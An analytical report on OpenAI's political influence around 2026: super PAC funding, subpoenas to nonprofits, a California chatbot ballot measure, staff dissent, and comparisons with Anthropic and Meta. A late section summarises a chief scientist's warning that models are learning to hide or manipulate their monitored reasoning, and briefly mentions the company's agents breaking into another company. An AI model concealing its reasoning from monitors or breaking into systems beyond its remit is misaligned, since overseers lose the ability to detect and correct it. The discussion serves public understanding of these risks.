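OpenAI's domestic and international plans both depend on Congress passing a national AI law. In 2026 Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped to fund, spent tens of millions of dollars to influence congressional elections. OpenAI says it neither funded nor ran that campaign. OpenAI itself proposed a ballot measure in California and subpoenaed nonprofits that opposed the company.

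| Act | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| $25 million to Leading the Future | Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, personally |
| $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump | Brockman, personally |
| More than $200,000 promised to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules | A group of OpenAI employees, personally |
| Reported advice to Leading the Future | Lehane, in a capacity that is disputed |
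| Subpoenas to nonprofits | OpenAI |
| California ballot measure on children and chatbots | OpenAI |

### Leading the Future and its model

Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million between them. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated.

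Published totals for the super PAC's fundraising differ widely. Lapowsky reports that it raised $125 million in 2025 alone, but Encode AI, the safety group that employs Nathan Calvin, put the total at just over $75 million in June 2026. The lower figure is probably the money the super PAC had received. The Revolving Door Project describes the Brockmans' $25 million as roughly a third of its funding, which implies a total of about $75 million. In June, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put its spending at about $24 million and its cash at $50 million, which add up to about the same amount. The higher figure may include pledges, and at least one large pledge, a second $25 million from the Brockmans, never arrived.

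The network's Think Big committee supports Democrats, and its American Mission committee supports Republicans. By July 2026, Think Big had spent over $15 million on ten Democratic House races, and American Mission had spent over $8 million on 18 Republican races for the House and Senate. More than half of Think Big's money went toward opposing one candidate, Alex Bores.

A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In June 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected it to fake social media accounts. One, posing as an AI critic, posted memes promoting violence against the technology. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

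Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane had helped set up. Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's chief spokesperson. According to The Argument, a politician who opposed crypto could expect Fairshake to pay for attack ads or for ads supporting an opponent. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Both lost, which gave other candidates reason to be careful about crypto regulation.

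Fairshake also gives smaller sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friendly politicians and raises the super PAC's success rate. In the 2026 elections, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future's results in competitive races are therefore a better way to judge it than its overall record.

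### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, began running for Congress in 2025 in New York's 12th district in Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the party's primary would effectively decide the race. In November, while Governor Hochul was negotiating the act's final text, Leading the Future pledged to keep Bores out of Congress. Encode AI reports that the group promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians in any state who "play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI.

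Such an early announcement is unusual, since it gives the target months to raise money and prepare. Bores told Lapowsky that its purpose was "to try to scare anyone else from taking action". This is plausible, because a threat against Bores can deter other state legislators who are considering AI bills, even if he wins.

Some of the attack ads had little to do with AI regulation and instead accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", because he had once led Palantir's work for the US government and the company had a contract with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he left Palantir over that contract. Leading the Future was itself taking money from one of Palantir's founders. Attacking Bores over deportations makes tactical sense, since Democratic voters in Manhattan probably cared more about them than about incident reports from AI developers.

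The super PAC spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. The Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) treated the race as a fight within the industry, but a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million on Micah Lasher, a state legislator whom Nadler had endorsed.

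Lasher won the primary on 23 June. Bores came second with 35% of the vote, just over 4,000 votes behind. The margin was small enough that $8 million of attack ads, Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's money could each have decided the result.

Leading the Future got little from the result in policy terms. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he too campaigned on AI safety, so the district was going to send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress whichever of the two won. If the aim was to deter other legislators from sponsoring AI safety laws, the campaign may have worked better, although Axios doubted that it would frighten future candidates. Legislators rarely announce that they have dropped a bill out of fear of a super PAC, so the campaign's deterrent effect is very hard to measure.

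Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. Fortune judged that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

### How its candidates did in November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million for AI money in the race.

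| Contest | Leading the Future's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois 2nd district, Democratic primary, March | More than $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary, June | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |

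Fortune (2026) reported that a second AI-backed group spent about $1 million in the Illinois primary attacking Jackson, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout. OpenAI employees had said in July that they would pool money for the Guardrails Alliance, so people at the company were helping to fund opposing sides of the AI policy debate.

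Leading the Future did better in safe seats. Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer, two Democrats it had backed, easily kept their seats, according to White's *Election results*. Both would almost certainly have won without its support.

The November losses are weaker evidence of a backlash against AI money than they appear. Democrats also won Senate races in Ohio, Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night, so Graham might well have lost even without the AI industry's support. Still, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Andrews evidently thought that a link to AI would hurt Graham, her opponent. Fairshake spent heavily in the $64 million crypto campaign to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. White argues that these super PACs get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid.

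Altman had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. OpenAI's president had paid for the strategy Altman was criticising, though OpenAI does not accept it as its own.

### What connects OpenAI to the super PAC

On 1 June 2026, three weeks before the New York primary, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal. OpenAI said it does not direct the group "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it.

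The claim about donations is the easiest to check, because super PACs must disclose their donors. Press accounts of Leading the Future's funding name the Brockmans but not OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among companies and people that together gave over $180 million to industry super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Because that figure is a combined total, it does not establish that OpenAI gave to a super PAC. US law would have allowed OpenAI to give to one, and Anthropic has given company money to Public First, so OpenAI has been more restrained than its main competitor in this respect.

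However, OpenAI's statement did not mention donations to nonprofits that hide their donors or spending on ballot measures, and the company was backing a ballot measure of its own that year.

The evidence about Lehane's role is more contested. Lapowsky writes that Leading the Future "was created with Lehane's input", and cites a report in *The Information* that he "provides informal advice" to it. The Revolving Door Project cites *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that he had "initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly policies with Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI referred Lapowsky's questions about the super PAC to the group, which did not reply.

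None of these accounts, as Lapowsky and the Revolving Door Project relay them, includes a named witness or a quoted document. Lehane probably had some involvement, since several outlets have reported it, but its extent is unknown. The Revolving Door Project calls setting up the super PAC one of his first acts at OpenAI, which this evidence does not support. Leading the Future launched 16 months after he joined, and he could have taken part in early conversations without setting it up.

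OpenAI's statement and the press reports could both be true. A company can decline to direct a super PAC while one of its executives advises it, and OpenAI said in its statement that employees may advise political organisations in a personal capacity. Lehane may also have stopped giving advice before June. If he was still advising the group at the time, OpenAI's claim to have no "visibility" is harder to accept, because an adviser usually learns something about the plans. The personal exemption also fits Lehane badly, because political strategy is his job at OpenAI and it is hard to see how he could set aside the company's interests when advising a group that campaigns on AI law.

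Brockman's donations raise the same problem. OpenAI told Lapowsky that he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025 in a personal capacity, and legally the money was his. But *Wired* has reported that Lehane advised Brockman on his political spending, which Brockman described as serving OpenAI's mission. The White House is also likely to remember where Brockman works, so OpenAI could benefit from the donations even though it didn't make them.

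OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future also share the goal of federal preemption, although OpenAI has endorsed state safety laws too. The super PAC spent about $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the House draft that Lehane praised in July. The two organisations would share this goal even if they never spoke, since most large AI developers would find a single federal rule convenient.

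### Employees and the second $25 million

Leading the Future announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. It told *The New York Times* in February that the second payment would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that no payment came in the first half of 2026.

Many OpenAI employees disliked the donation, and some saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's choices about where to spend, according to Stan. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the June statement before OpenAI published it. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to them on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC was reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there. He and his wife had "no plans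 to donate more at this time".

The *Times* made the message public on 30 September. Two days later, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, and credited the employees with the reversal. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Brockman's words support the view that employees played a part, because he cited the distraction at work as his concern and did not say he had changed his mind about the super PAC's aims. His wording also left him free to donate again later.

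The reversal had little effect on the midterm campaign. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, so it evidently did not need the Brockmans' second payment to fund the races it had chosen.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI's conflict with nonprofits grew out of a plan, announced in December 2024, to restructure as a for-profit company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a rival, was already suing OpenAI and objected to the change. Several nonprofits also opposed it, arguing that it would set a dangerous precedent for charities. The nonprofit Encode filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone outside the case, in Musk's lawsuit.

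In 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena the leaders of several of these nonprofits, including Encode. A sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to Calvin's home. Lapowsky reports that OpenAI used it to demand all documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53.

Calvin argued on LinkedIn that OpenAI was trying to intimidate supporters of a bill that would bind the company. He denied that Musk was funding Encode and called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". Kwon replied on X that the subpoenas were "a routine step in litigation". OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, is in charge of gathering evidence for lawsuits.

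Kwon's defence is reasonable as far as Musk is concerned. Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit, and if Musk had been secretly paying groups to oppose the restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted to know. The suspicion had some basis, because Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in the past. (The institute has also funded the organisation that publishes Lapowsky's article.) Deputies routinely deliver court papers, so the visit to Calvin's home does not by itself show an intent to frighten him.

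The request about SB 53 is harder to defend, because a bill on safety frameworks and incident reports has no obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI could argue that any contact between Musk and Encode was relevant. But Encode, a small nonprofit with far less money for lawyers than OpenAI, also learned from the request that its work on a bill could become evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Lapowsky mentions no court ruling on whether the requests were proper.

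OpenAI made similarly broad demands of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Adam had misused the product. They asked for the mental health records of his extended family, the family's communications with the media, and videos, eulogies and guest lists from his memorial service.

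Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said the message was that OpenAI would make the case "hell" for them. He thought many of the questions resembled opposition research, the work of collecting damaging facts about a political opponent, in which Lehane made his career. But Edelson admitted that he had no evidence of Lehane's involvement, and OpenAI said it was inaccurate to suggest any. The subpoenas and the demands in the Raine case do resemble the method Lehane has described in public of exposing critics' backers and making attacks have consequences for the attacker. This is only weak evidence that Lehane was involved, because aggressive corporate lawyers often use the same tactics without a political strategist's advice.

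### The California ballot measure on children and chatbots

Lehane's role in the ballot measure is much clearer, because OpenAI has confirmed it. The dispute began in October 2025, when Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have made companies meet basic safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the child safety group Common Sense Media, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by large tech companies.

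California lets citizens and companies bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to a public vote. Common Sense released a ballot initiative that same month. It would have banned children from using certain AI systems, banned phones in schools, and let parents and children sue major AI companies.

OpenAI had introduced its own initiative by December, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the state would have two on the subject. CalMatters (2026) found that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law. Under both measures, if voters approved the two, only the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the stricter rules by persuading voters to prefer the milder ones, without arguing against protecting children. Common Sense called OpenAI's measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo".

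In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media unexpectedly agreed to drop both initiatives and back a single one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. It would have given parents more control over children's use of chatbots and required independent safety audits, with the state's attorney general enforcing the rules. Common Sense gave up its proposals for a school phone ban and a right to sue. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to two people with knowledge of the arrangement cited in a news report republished by MEXC, a crypto exchange.

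In Common Sense Media's announcement, its head, James Steyer, called the joint measure the strongest of its kind in the country and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Steyer has known Lehane for years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Lapowsky that Lehane had led the decision to introduce the competing initiative out of a sense of urgency about protecting children. She said the joint measure was "exactly what we set out to achieve".

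If that was the aim from the start, it is odd that OpenAI first proposed something close to existing law. The rival initiative makes more sense as a bargaining tool. Common Sense faced an expensive campaign it might lose, and it accepted a weaker measure backed by OpenAI's money. It still got more than OpenAI had first offered, including the audits.

More than two dozen other child safety groups, including Encode and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure and dissolve its ballot committee while legislators worked on a bill. According to Decrypt, they argued that the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and restricted families' ability to bring claims. The last objection was especially relevant because OpenAI was defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit at the time. An advocate quoted by LAist suspected that OpenAI wanted to use the threat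 of a public vote to negotiate a milder law with legislators. Legislators also find it harder to amend a law that voters have approved, so any weaknesses in the measure could have lasted for years.

The legislature passed the state's new rules on children and chatbots as SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and it includes audits and parental controls, as did the joint ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense. It is unclear when, or whether, they formally withdrew that measure. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presented OpenAI's part in negotiating SB 1119 as a change in how it deals with state regulation. Less than a year earlier, the company had responded to a demand for stricter rules by sponsoring competing rules of its own.

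## Evidence on whether the staff drove the changes

OpenAI built up its political staff in the same years that it dropped its support for licensing, asked for preemption and later supported mandatory testing. The overlap does not prove that the staff caused these changes, because the company's products, revenue and competitors were changing too. People who worked at OpenAI can say more about who argued for each position. Anthropic and Meta are a useful comparison because they faced the same bills with different staff. Researchers have also begun to study how AI companies influence policy.

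### The employees who supported SB 1047

Some of OpenAI's researchers publicly disagreed with the company's opposition to SB 1047. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta released a statement supporting the bill on 9 September 2024. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. One signatory, Jan Leike, had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people.

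Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the company's letter against the bill, but Lapowsky reports that he sent staff a note encouraging them to sign the employees' statement if they wanted to. OpenAI did not change its position, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

A former employee told Lapowsky that longtime staff had seen SB 1047 as fairly light-touch and were surprised that the company fought it. The former employee said the policy team "was just like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported". This is the most direct claim by an insider that the policy staff pulled OpenAI away from its researchers, but it is one anonymous account. The public statement confirms that some staff did disagree, though it is unclear how many, because the 120 signatories came from several companies and included people who had already left. OpenAI alone had well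 over a thousand employees.

The dates make it hard to attribute the decision to Lehane. In its August letter, OpenAI thanked Senator Wiener's staff for engaging with the company "over the last several months", so the two sides had been discussing the bill well before Lehane took over policy that month, though he was already a vice president.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who had resigned from OpenAI, blamed Altman. Business Insider reported that they wrote that he had repeatedly supported the idea of regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization" of its position on the bill. If the researchers were right, the company's habit of praising regulation in general and resisting particular laws came from its chief executive. OpenAI lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2022, well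 before Lehane's time, which fits their view.

### Brundage's departure and the end of his team

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, about two months after Lehane took charge of policy. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years. In his last job, as senior adviser for AGI readiness, he told executives and the board how well prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

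Brundage wanted more time for research and thought some of it would have more impact outside industry. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, because "people are right to question policy ideas coming from industry". He felt he had done much of what he came to OpenAI to do. He wrote that the company had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

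Lapowsky cites this complaint in her account of OpenAI's more aggressive politics. Brundage's post supports a more modest conclusion, since he did not mention Lehane or lobbying and still recommended OpenAI as a place to work for many or most people. Arguments about publishing had also begun before Lehane arrived. Meyer (2024) recalls in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Altman clashed with Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over a research paper in 2023.

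As he left OpenAI, Brundage also warned that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He and the company's lobbyists wanted similar things for the AI Safety Institute. He wanted Congress to fund it robustly, and OpenAI had endorsed a bill that July to make it permanent.

OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists, who had recently been a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, and some of their projects went to Mission Alignment, a group Joshua Achiam was setting up to promote the company's mission. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to pursue policy research outside industry.

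Mission Alignment did not last long either. OpenAI broke it up in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company had also disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, so the reorganisations went beyond policy work and probably had several causes. These accounts contain no claim that Lehane asked for them. Still, global affairs kept growing while OpenAI dispersed people who could study policy without having to argue for the company's side, which left executives with fewer such colleagues to ask for a second opinion on a bill.

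### Cunningham and the economic research team

Tom Cunningham, an economist on Chatterji's team who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In his farewell message, he wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to a December *WIRED* report summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

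According to *WIRED*'s sources, at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Some of the sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred to promote good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

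Kwon responded to the departure in a Slack message to staff. He wrote that he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". An OpenAI spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told *WIRED* that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

Both sides may be right, since a team can grow while its managers become more selective about what it publishes. Kwon gave a reason for OpenAI to treat findings differently from how a university would. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois described Lehane's view to Lapowsky in similar terms, saying he thinks that "pointing out challenges isn't enough" and that the company must also offer solutions. But an economist who finds that AI is taking jobs from young people may have no solution to offer. If managers hold the paper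 back until someone thinks of one, the public learns about the problem later, even though nobody has censored the result.

Bourgeois defended the team's work as rigorous and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Chatterji, who had been the Commerce Department's chief economist under President Biden. She also said that OpenAI relies on technical input to form its policy positions. The appointment counts in Lehane's favour, because a political chief with no interest in research would have had little reason to seek a chief economist. But it also gave him influence over who would lead the research, and Cunningham's complaint came from the team Chatterji led.

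Cunningham's message is stronger evidence than the anonymous former employee's account because he gave his reasons to colleagues under his own name. But his complaint was about research on the economy, so it does not explain why OpenAI turned against licensing or later accepted audits. The former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence contributed to some safety-focused staff leaving, but Lapowsky does not say who they were.

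### Dissent over the subpoenas and the super PAC

OpenAI's staff dissented again in October 2025, after Nathan Calvin of Encode described the subpoena he had received. Achiam, then still head of Mission Alignment, responded on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He agreed that Elon Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he thought there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, and that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

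Other recipients described very broad demands. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

Achiam's fear for his career suggests that senior staff did not feel entirely free to criticise the company's political tactics. But he kept a senior position, and Kwon had openly allowed dissent the year before. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes former employee Steven Adler, who suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas. If so, the researchers' earlier silence did not mean they approved.

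Kwon, who works outside global affairs, defended OpenAI over SB 1047, the economists' research and the subpoenas. Lehane may have advised him each time, but the public record shows Kwon playing a larger part in these disputes than critics usually describe. Critics tend to use Lehane's career to explain almost everything OpenAI does in politics.

Lehane's involvement in the super PAC Leading the Future may have been closer than OpenAI has acknowledged. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles believe he chose Josh Vlasto as one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked, but that does not confirm it.

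Many OpenAI employees gave money to supporters of AI regulation. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and one other candidate, according to an analysis cited by Inc. (2026). Mission Local found that Anthropic's chief executive and staff gave to groups that favour regulation, while donations from people at OpenAI were split. The Guardrails Alliance, which OpenAI employees support, had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of Leading the Future's total.

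Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told Inc. that the donations suggested OpenAI's staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". The staff had some success, since Brockman told them in June that he planned no more donations to the super PAC. The employees who supported SB 1047 in 2024 had no comparable success.

### Pachocki's essay and the September policy

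The best evidence for OpenAI's claim that technical staff shape its policy comes from September 2026. On 6 September the company's chief scientist published an essay in *An Alien Mind* that called for "extreme caution" (Pachocki 2026). Lehane quoted the phrase three days later when he asked Congress for mandatory regulation.

Jakub Pachocki's concern was partly about the safety method of monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning during training, because a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also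 getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The conclusion was awkward for the company to publish because it concerned its main product, and it gave lawmakers a technical reason to act.

The table compares his proposals with Lehane's and with what OpenAI had already requested.

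| Subject | Pachocki, 6 September | Lehane, 9 September | Earlier requests by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Widely mandated "safety bars" for continued development | Mandatory national regulation based on capabilities | Mandatory testing, in June 2026 |
| Outside checks | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Independent assessors and auditors | Yearly audits, in June 2026 |
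| Slowing down | Voluntary slowdowns until shared safety bars exist | Slow or stop work that OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard | A possible limit on capability growth, in 2023 |
| International action | A top priority for governments | Compatible standards on when to slow or stop | A standards forum, proposed in spring 2026 |

Pachocki's essay cannot have caused OpenAI to accept mandatory testing or audits, since the company had already accepted them in June. The essay matches the new part of Lehane's request much better, his willingness to let safety rules slow AI development. OpenAI's researchers were also best placed to measure the jump in capabilities that Lehane gave as a reason for endorsing some of the California bills.

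Three days is very little time to write a new policy in response to an essay, so Pachocki and Lehane had more likely been discussing the same internal results for some time. OpenAI may also have already decided to ask for regulation after the Hugging Face breach in July, and Lehane may have used the essay to support that decision. The order of publication does not help settle which explanation is right, but internal drafts from August would help.

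Lehane's version was milder and left out Pachocki's judgement that labs could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, while Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow down if a risk became unacceptable. The political staff seem to have kept most of the substance but worded it to commit the company to less.

Pachocki also gave reasons for continuing development, not just for caution. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He thought the need for defences against other people's AI was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Giving researchers more influence over policy would therefore not always lead OpenAI to ask for stricter limits.

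Seniority probably explains much of the contrast with 2024. The employees who supported SB 1047 were trying to overturn their leaders' decision, whereas Pachocki is one of the leaders. OpenAI also had more reason to listen in 2026, after its own agents had broken into another company and the government had begun restricting new models.

### How Anthropic and Meta compare

Anthropic spends more on federal lobbying than OpenAI, and Meta spends more than either, according to Axios. Yet Anthropic has usually asked for more regulation than OpenAI, which is evidence against the idea that a larger lobbying operation makes a company favour weaker rules.

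| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked to comply by other routes; later supported the law | Endorsed it shortly before it passed | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Praised the governor's rewrite | Criticised an early version, then welcomed the final law | Unclear |
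| Preemption, 2025 | Wanted it for companies that volunteered for testing | Opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws | Its lobbyists supported the moratorium |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, the same day as OpenAI's letter of opposition. He believed that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic had asked for particular changes that weakened the bill. At its suggestion, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue a developer for careless safety practices when no catastrophe had yet happened. Anthropic then gave the amended bill some support, while OpenAI objected to California regulating the subject at all.

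Anthropic was less favourable to the RAISE Act at first. Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's early policy team before co-founding Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. OpenAI has made the same argument about several state bills, so a policy chief with a research background can evidently object to a safety bill for much the same reasons as a professional lobbyist.

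The two companies are also closer on preemption than they appear in the table. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a *New York Times* article in June 2025, but he also wrote that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws. OpenAI made a similar offer in its June 2026 blueprint, but its plan, unlike Anthropic's, would not let the government block an unsafe model.

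Meta took the weakest positions of the three and spent the most. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that lobbyists acting for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Politico reported that super PACs backed by Meta and Google later spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because it published the weights of its models at the time, so it had little control over what other people did with them and more to fear from liability.

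Across the three companies, spending on lobbyists is weak evidence of whether a company wants strong rules. Three cases cannot establish a general pattern, but OpenAI's own history is consistent with this one. Its lobbying spending grew while its support for regulation weakened in 2024 and 2025, and kept growing as that support recovered in 2026. A company's leaders and business seem to have more influence on which policies it supports, and its lobbyists more influence on how far those policies advance. Anthropic's leaders, for example, left OpenAI wanting to build a more trusted model, and they supported stronger rules before the company had spent most of its lobbying money.

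### Research on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the usual academic name for what OpenAI's critics fear. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This sets a high standard of proof for any claim of capture by OpenAI. Critics would have to show, for example, that the company changed the RAISE Act and that the public was worse off as a result.

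The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, mostly in the US. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it means |
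|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, dinners, events and other direct lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers whose work reaches policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, which is the older theory of capture and the one AI companies' opponents often cite. According to eWeek, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made this argument in 2025 when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators.

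The counts show which channels experts considered important, but not how much effect any of them had. The interviews also took place before Lehane joined OpenAI, so they cannot measure what he changed, but they do show that experts were already worried about several of these tactics.

OpenAI has tried to set the agenda. One interviewee said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the US can win an AI race with China. OpenAI used a version of this argument throughout its March 2025 submission to the White House, although it still proposed some rules. Newer work suggests the wider industry relies on similar arguments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Among the most common were claims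 that regulation stifles innovation or is mere red tape. Kwon, in his letter on SB 1047, and Lehane, in his 2025 letter to Newsom, both claimed that regulation stifles innovation.

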